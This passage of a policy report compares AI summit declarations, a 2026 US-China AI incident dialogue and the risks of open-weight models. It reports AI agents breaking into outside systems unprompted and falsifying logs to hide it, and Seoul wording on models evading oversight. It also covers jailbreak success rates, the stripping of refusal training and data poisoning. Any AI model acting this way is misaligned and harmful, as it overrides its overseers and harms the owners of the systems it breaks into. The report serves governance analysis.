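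| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | – | Shared benefits; "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park and devoted it to the most advanced models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. They agreed that these models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. The United States and China therefore both accepted a text that covers all three families of harm.

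The declaration's promises are much softer. The governments agreed to identify risks of shared concern, support a research network and build "respective risk-based policies", while noting that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Beijing could read that clause as allowing it to keep treating forbidden speech as a safety risk, and Washington could read it as allowing testing to stay voluntary.

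On the second day, a smaller group issued a separate statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. China is not named, but it may never have had the chance to sign. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants in that day's senior meeting and would not explain why. China's science ministry disclosed afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended.

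### What China left unsigned in Seoul

The same ten countries and the European Union held the leaders' session of the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. They issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) and attached a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). China signed neither text, but it did not refuse them either, since the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Beijing would have been unlikely to sign the declaration anyway, because it includes a call to "protect and promote democratic values".

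China attended the ministers' meeting on 22 May but is not among the 27 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments present, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that Chinese delegates joined the discussions on safety.

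The ministers' statement comes closest of all the summit texts to a mandate limited to catastrophic risk. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which the danger would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

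CSIS's account of the summit does not explain why China did not sign, and Beijing is not known to have given a reason. The list of harms is an unlikely cause, because TC260's chatbot rules from three months earlier contained a warning about much the same dangers. The references to human rights are probably not the cause either, since China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, which also contain them.

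A likelier obstacle is that the ministers recognised a growing role for governments in "promoting credible external evaluations" of advanced models developed in their countries, and planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes. China had no such institute at the time. Beijing may also have disliked joining a process whose leaders' session had excluded it. Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley and are also missing from the ministers' list, so China's absence may have had no political meaning.

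### Why the United States refused the Paris text

France shifted the focus of the series to investment and access to AI, and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. It invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100. The summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

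The resulting Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. The signatories launched a platform for AI in the public interest and supported observatories to study AI's effects on energy use and jobs. A short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" commends the earlier summits and names one danger, the risk to "information integrity", which is a harm through content. The paragraph does not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

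About 60 governments and regional bodies signed, China among them. The United States did not, and Reuters reported that it gave no immediate explanation. Its objections are therefore known only at second hand. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. Those references are easy to find in the text:

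- "Inclusive" and "Sustainable" are both in the title.
- The signatories mention the "diversity of the AI ecosystem", "gender equality" and "linguistic diversity".
- They welcome an observatory on AI's energy use.
- They make "coordination in international governance" a priority and support new UN bodies for AI.

The Trump administration has also opposed diversity programmes and climate policy at home. Before the summit, Transformer obtained a draft of the declaration dated 30 January and warned that the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" made it doubtful that the United States would sign. The final text is nearly identical to that draft, so if the Americans asked the French to change those words, the French did not do so.

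None of the reported American objections concerns safety. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit suggests that the administration might well have refused a text with more about safety in it too. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, in the version Reuters published, adding that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

Vance did describe some uses of AI as dangerous. In Paris he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech", and promised to block them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). CSIS thinks he was hinting at China. He also attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". The threat he described was government control of content, which in China is part of what *anquan* requires.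 The two governments would have disagreed immediately over an agency with authority over content.

### Why Britain refused as well

Britain, which had started the summit series, gave reasons for refusing that were quite unlike those reported for the United States. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions AI raises for national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also thought the declaration failed to reflect British policy on opportunity.

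In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the summit or objecting to environmental language in general. A British government source quoted by PYMNTS complained about specific wording that Britain had been unable to change.

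Britain may also have refused to sign the Paris declaration partly to stay close to Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that Britain should consider staying out if the Americans did. Still, the official reason is consistent with Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. If that reason is sincere, Britain refused partly because the text was too vague.

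### What China gained by signing

China gave up very little by signing the Paris declaration, which sets no limits on models and requires no outside testing. The declaration supports open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", so each government can keep applying its own content rules. The signatories also called for AI that is "human rights based", but they did not define the phrase, and the state-run China Daily (2025) repeated it in its report of the signing.

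In return, China could appear as the cooperative power while much of the news that day was about the American and British refusals. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that China wanted to work with other countries on AI security and promote a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. The text also suited China because the signatories promised help for developing countries and asked for a larger UN role, both of which China has argued for since its 2023 initiative. China announced its new safety association at about the same time, so it had something to show delegates who still cared about the Bletchley agenda.

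Signing the Paris text is poor evidence that Beijing is willing to accept international rules, because nine months earlier it had not signed a more substantive text.

### How the New Delhi text won both signatures

India held the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, as did Britain and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). The declaration came out a day late. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

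This was possible partly because the New Delhi Declaration required nothing of its signatories. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities across countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

The choice of subjects also helped. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to member states, opens with the principle of welfare and happiness for all and the need to share AI's benefits. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists economic growth, science, wider sharing of AI resources, and secure and trusted systems among the final declaration's seven themes. Washington could emphasise growth, and Beijing access for poorer countries. The signatories also affirmed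 respect for national sovereignty, which reassures any government that fears foreign interference in its rules.

The wording on safety also suited both governments. The sentence Daily Sabah quotes calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but omits "safe", which appears beside "secure" in the Paris text. The omission fitted the Trump administration's preference for "security" over "safety", and Chinese uses one word for both.

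American officials cannot have objected to inclusion itself, however. Fortune describes the New Delhi principles as "inclusive" and "human-centric", and Vikaspedia reports that the signatories supported stronger international cooperation. The administration accepted some of the vocabulary in India that it had reportedly disliked in France. It may have objected more to the plans for international governance, or it may have wanted better relations with India.

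### The General Assembly and the UN's plans for AI

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The leaders in Seoul noted two months later that it was adopted by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked it. Allowing a resolution to pass is a weaker act than signing a declaration. Still, the Biden administration accepted a text on "sustainable development", whereas the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris text, which had "sustainable" in its title.

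In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology that provides for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. China and the other signatories of the Paris declaration reaffirmed their commitment to set up both. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration.

The UN panel is separate from the group led by Yoshua Bengio that wrote the first International AI Safety Report. That group's work grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Bengio published the report a week before the Paris summit. A joint agency could use either group's findings, but the UN panel would suit Beijing better, which wants the United Nations to play the main role. The reported American complaint about multilateralism suggests that Washington would be less comfortable with the panel. The summits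 may not be a lasting alternative, since some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for the summits to end and relying on existing bodies, including the UN's.

### Did vaguer wording win both signatures?

A declaration might have to become less precise before both governments will accept it. Comparing the wording of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts is one way to check this.

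| Subject | Bletchley (both signed) | Seoul ministers (United States, not China) | Paris (China, not the United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | Models that help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Ability or tendency "to evade human oversight" | Not mentioned |
| Size of the harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | "severe risks" | Not mentioned |
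| What governments will do | Build "respective risk-based policies" | Promote "credible external evaluations"; identify thresholds for severe risk | "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| Room for national differences | "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | "different domestic capacities" | Open models "in compliance with countries frameworks" |

The wording became vaguer between Seoul and Paris, but this did not get both governments to sign. Both had signed the Bletchley declaration, which is quite explicit about catastrophe, but the United States refused the Paris text, the vaguest of the three on danger. The Paris text was probably vague because France wanted an optimistic summit and had invited far more countries than Britain had.

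The commitments in the declarations explain the pattern of signatures better than the dangers they describe. At Bletchley, governments described grave harms but left each country to decide what to do about them, and China signed. In Seoul, ministers described similar harms more exactly and added plans for outside evaluation and common thresholds, and China did not sign. The summits were only six months apart and China had the same leadership at both, so the change in the text, or in how the hosts treated China, is more likely to explain the difference than a change of view in Beijing.

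The American record is harder to interpret because the presidency changed hands between Seoul and Paris. Biden's officials signed the two texts that dealt seriously with catastrophic risk. Trump's officials refused to sign one text that ignored it and endorsed another that made no concrete commitments. Nobody has asked the Trump administration to sign a multilateral declaration as explicit as Seoul's. The closest it has come to signing one is the White House accord of September 2026, whose only signatories besides the president were American companies.

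All four declarations also leave out military AI. Like the texts from earlier summits, the Paris text covers only civil uses, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The ministers in Seoul were the most specific about weapons, but they wrote about non-state actors.

A drafter could therefore use the Bletchley paragraph on misuse and control to define the subject of an agency's mandate, noting that both governments had already accepted it. But the Bletchley text did not require either government to let anyone examine a model, and an agency that could not ask to examine models would have little to do.

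## The 2026 US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. About three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued that the two countries should set up a direct line for AI accidents. In September 2026, their governments agreed to build one.

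### Two accounts of one agreement

The agreement came out of trade talks. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Bessent's proposal did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xinhua's report of the meeting, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The Geneva talks did not count because they took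 place outside those consultations.

Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published its account of the results on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
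| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are worded so similarly that the governments must have negotiated most of the language, but they did not settle what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not use the term in its own text. The difference would matter only if American officials used the term in the narrower sense that researchers do.

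Neither government used the word "safety" in these passages. Chinese summaries of the agreement use the words for risks (风险) and benefits (惠益), not *anquan*, so the negotiators avoided the ambiguity that "AI safety" would cause in a treaty. But they introduced another ambiguity by using "incident", which neither side has defined.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups it produced. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

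### Why both governments could accept incidents as a subject

In the months before the summit, several AI systems broke into outside computer systems without being directed to. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

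If the same thing happened to a Chinese power company, its engineers would find an intruder working from American servers and covering its tracks, much as an American intelligence agency might. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

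A warning system for such cases requires few concessions from either leader. Trump can think that fears of extinction are a hoax and still want to know why a Chinese AI agent is inside an American hospital's network. Xi can call for AI to stay under human control without letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Neither has to accuse the other, because the agents in these cases acted without orders from any state.

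The break-ins probably contributed to the agreement, though this is an inference. Bessent made his proposal two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a similar intrusion would probably trigger a warning. Specialists had already wanted a hotline since at least 2024, but the break-ins gave officials a reason to hurry and an example of AI risk that did not depend on theories of superintelligence.

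The publicly known cases mostly involve American companies, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of their failures. If both governments reported honestly, Washington might therefore report more than Beijing at first. American officials would then have a reason to ask what Chinese laboratories are required to report, and China's negotiators may welcome that question less than the hotline itself.

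### What the channel needs

Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, since a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The United States has no federal rule requiring this. New York's reporting rule takes effect in January 2027, but companies will report to the state. In China, companies must report illegal content produced by their chatbots, but that rule was not written for an agent that escapes from a test. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, was still urging mandatory incident reporting at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

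The two sides also need a threshold for which incidents count. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's example is an agent that gets unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Of the 2026 incidents, the Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's, since it did no damage comparable to closing a hospital. The Australian case would meet neither, because the website belonged to a third country and OpenAI found no sign of serious harm.

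Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have the channel cover deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents in research. That would make it more useful but much harder to run, because a government that ordered an attack would have a strong incentive to call it an accident, while one that lost control of an agent would have good reason to say so.

Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies answer the line, but neither country has an obvious institution for this. CAISI, the American testing centre, has no permanent head and little money, and the China AI Safety and Development Association cannot order a company to hand over its logs. The CAC can, but its officials have more experience with policing online content than with AI agents that escape human control. Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should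 quickly reach the two leaders, so the staff would also need a way to contact them.

Finally, the channel must protect secrets, and Triolo believes its survival depends on this. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to describe a software flaw that the other side could exploit, or reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

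The governments have announced only the channel itself and, on the American side, Bessent's wish for quick warnings. EconoTimes found nothing in their public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning.

An unofficial Chinese account of the agenda is more detailed. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that September had been too rushed for specifics and that the next round would take them up. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the article, which suggests three subjects:

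- a shared way to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side does not report;
- a broader exchange in which more countries have a voice.

The second item is stricter than anything Bessent has proposed in public because it includes consequences when a government stays silent. In discussing the third, the article mentions deepfakes that damage social trust. If Chinese officials share that view, they could argue that a foreign deepfake about Taiwan is an "AI incident", and the published texts would not rule that out.

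### Bessent's list and the meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for warnings, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

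Testing before release is the most ambitious item because it could prevent incidents, whereas a hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong. But exchanging practices does not require anyone to test anything. An exchange fits the voluntary American approach, and Chinese officials could satisfy it by describing their chatbot question banks. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the specific subjects Bessent named.

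Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the Xinhua wording quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though neither government put this in writing.

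Trump took a different line in his remarks to the APEC summit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology and adding that "we have to be careful". This is consistent with his support for a hotline, which does not regulate anyone, but it conflicts with an agency whose rules would bind American companies and with Xi's request in July for shared international rules and technical standards.

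### Whether the November round took place

There is no good evidence that the first meeting took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, would not give a date and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. That answer fits a dialogue run by trade officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still placed the next exchange in November.

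No public account of a meeting on 27 November is known. In early December the Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Officials may have met quietly or by video, as they did that month for the new Board of Trade. If they did, they published no definition of an incident, no contact point and no date for another round. The two governments would probably have announced an agreement on any of these, since both had presented the dialogue as a success of the September summit.

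### What the agenda leaves out

The published agenda has no item on political content, so the talks exclude China's censorship rules and CAISI's tests of "CCP narratives". It also has nothing specific on biological weapons, although specialists from both countries agree more about them than about almost anything else. Xi's call in Washington to guard against "misuse or malicious use" would cover biological weapons. But an incident channel is poorly suited to them, because people might already be infected by the time a government could report that a terrorist had used a chatbot to make a pathogen.

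Bessent kept chips out of his September proposal, but he also negotiates trade with He, and the dispute over chips continues. Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced processors in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip restrictions among the frictions surrounding the Shenzhen meeting. The dispute could easily delay the AI talks because they are part of the trade consultations.

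Slowing development is missing from the agenda because neither government wants it. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the left-leaning Center for American Progress asked officials to take it up in September. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, supports the talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as conversations. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That is narrower than a general slowdown, and closer to something that Bessent's officials could discuss.

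Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, consider a narrow agenda good design. They looked at earlier arrangements between the two countries, such as the talks in which their navies and air forces discuss how to avoid collisions, and found that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides find them useful. Despite their narrow scope, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The two sides met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

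By that standard, the AI dialogue has the right scope but has not yet shown that it can meet regularly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. If so, adding content, chips or a slowdown would probably have prevented any agreement, and leaving them out was sensible. The weakness is in what both governments did accept. They have published neither a definition of an incident nor the name of an office to call, although doing so would not reduce either country's technological lead. Abiri argues that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring it closer to the work of a safety agency, but the two governments are some distance from agreeing on when to hold back a model, since they have not yet agreed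 on when to call each other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

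## Open-weight models as safety measure or safety risk

Holding back a model matters most when its developer plans to publish the trained parameters, or weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private and sell access over the internet, so a safety rule on publication would affect Chinese companies more.

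### What publishing the weights changes

With a closed model, every request passes through computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, strengthen a safeguard that someone has beaten, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users run their own copies and the developer has none of these options. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, comes with the weights, but a user can remove it with further training. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, this takes little skill or money, and Hugging Face already offers thousands of model versions with the guardrails deliberately removed.

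The safeguards on closed models fail too. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half after ten attempts. But a company that notices an attack on its closed model can fix the weakness for every user at once, while someone who has removed the safeguards from an open model keeps the unprotected copy for good.

Open-weight models have solid advantages, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes alongside the dangers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to the developer, adapt it to a task and pay only for computing. The developer cannot alter or discontinue the hospital's copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

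Supporters also argue that openness improves security because more people can look for flaws and fix them, according to Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. Experience with open-source software gives this argument some support, but the argument applies less well to AI. Programmers can read faulty code and publish a correction, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, and outsiders who repair a model fix only their own copy. Access to the weights helps more with detecting tampering. The International AI Safety Report says that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can compromise a model. Anyone with the weights can test for such damage without asking the developer.

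### Openness in Chinese policy

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to help poorer countries close the gap in AI (official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that Chinese diplomats could readily use against a proposal to restrict open models.

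Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* describes the speech as presenting China's open models as a global public good. This is a fair description of Chinese policy but goes a little beyond the text. Xi said that China provides "international public goods relating to AI", but his examples were diplomatic, such as a UN resolution on capacity-building and the founding of WAICO, which had signed up 29 member countries. He discussed open source in relation to economic growth and did not mention it in his passage on security.

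After the speech, Xi made a more concrete proposal at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, a meeting of large emerging economies. He suggested an AI open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the group, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). The newspaper describes the aim as giving developing countries an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems.

The specialists at TC260 have been more cautious. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that a defect in a popular base model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and that criminals can more easily train their own "malicious models". TC260 asks only for better assessment of how flaws spread from base models, which addresses the first risk but not the second.

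China's binding rules hardly regulate the publication of weights either. A company that only posts weights for download is arguably not offering a public service under the 2023 measures. A Chinese firm must go through the CAC to offer a public chatbot built on those weights, but a criminal abroad can download and use them without doing so.

Beijing also has doubts about openness that have little to do with misuse. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the government was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models, and described a growing tension between China's promotion of open source and its stricter national security agenda. Chinese companies strongly support open weights, according to Business Report, and the break-ins by American AI systems have strengthened the Chinese argument that open models can help defend against unsafe technology. Chinese officials who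 want to restrict publication would therefore be opposing both the industry and the position Xi took in Shanghai.

### American support for open models and its limits

The Trump administration also favors open models, provided they are American. Its July 2025 Action Plan encourages them, and Özcan and colleagues note that Washington sees "geostrategic value" in the most advanced ones. Much like Xi, the administration reasons that developers around the world who build on a country's models come to depend on its technology.

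American officials criticise Chinese open models mainly for weak safeguards. CAISI, which had evaluated DeepSeek unfavourably in 2025, reported on 17 September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic analysis, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

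Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so its figures need independent confirmation. Government testers have reported similar results for other Chinese models, including Kimi K3. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated requests.

American open models have the same basic weakness. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. It trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and published the weights of gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without guardrails have appeared since, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI was more careful, but it too decided alone, by its own standards,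 whether to release its model.

Washington has also shown how abruptly it can cut off a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. It had released Fable widely only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The two are versions of the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards against uses such as hacking and went only to a limited group.

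*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's account in National Law Review, calls the US directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had covered the chips and tools used to build AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials appeared worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company replied that other public models could do the same, and that halting products over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

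The order divided Americans who agree that these models can be dangerous. In LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defends the order on national security grounds. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that requires fair procedures and technical evidence. The company had already fallen out with the administration that year over military use of its models, which makes it harder to tell how much the order was about safety.

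For a customer in Nairobi or Jakarta, the order was a good argument for open weights. Foreign users lost access to Fable in one evening because of a decision in Washington that nobody explained to them. The Commerce Department could not similarly cut off a model that people had already downloaded.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models will later be able to do roughly what today's best closed model can, and defenders have until then to prepare. AISI measured this gap for cyberattacks by finding the closed model whose results an open model matched, then comparing their release dates. Its main test gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged over four levels of difficulty from technically trained novice to expert. A second test averaged the models' progress over ten runs of a simulated 32-step network attack, which was later used to test Kimi K3.

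| Open model and test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 70 separate tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70 separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, simulated network | Fell short of Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, Epoch's cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

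AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has probably narrowed. The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tested a later model with a different method, and its figure is too close to AISI's to show whether the gap has changed again.

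AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on fewer scenarios, and a model may stall as much from a lack of persistence as from a lack of hacking skill. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. On the other hand, the simulated network had no active defenders. AISI also warns against assuming that open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

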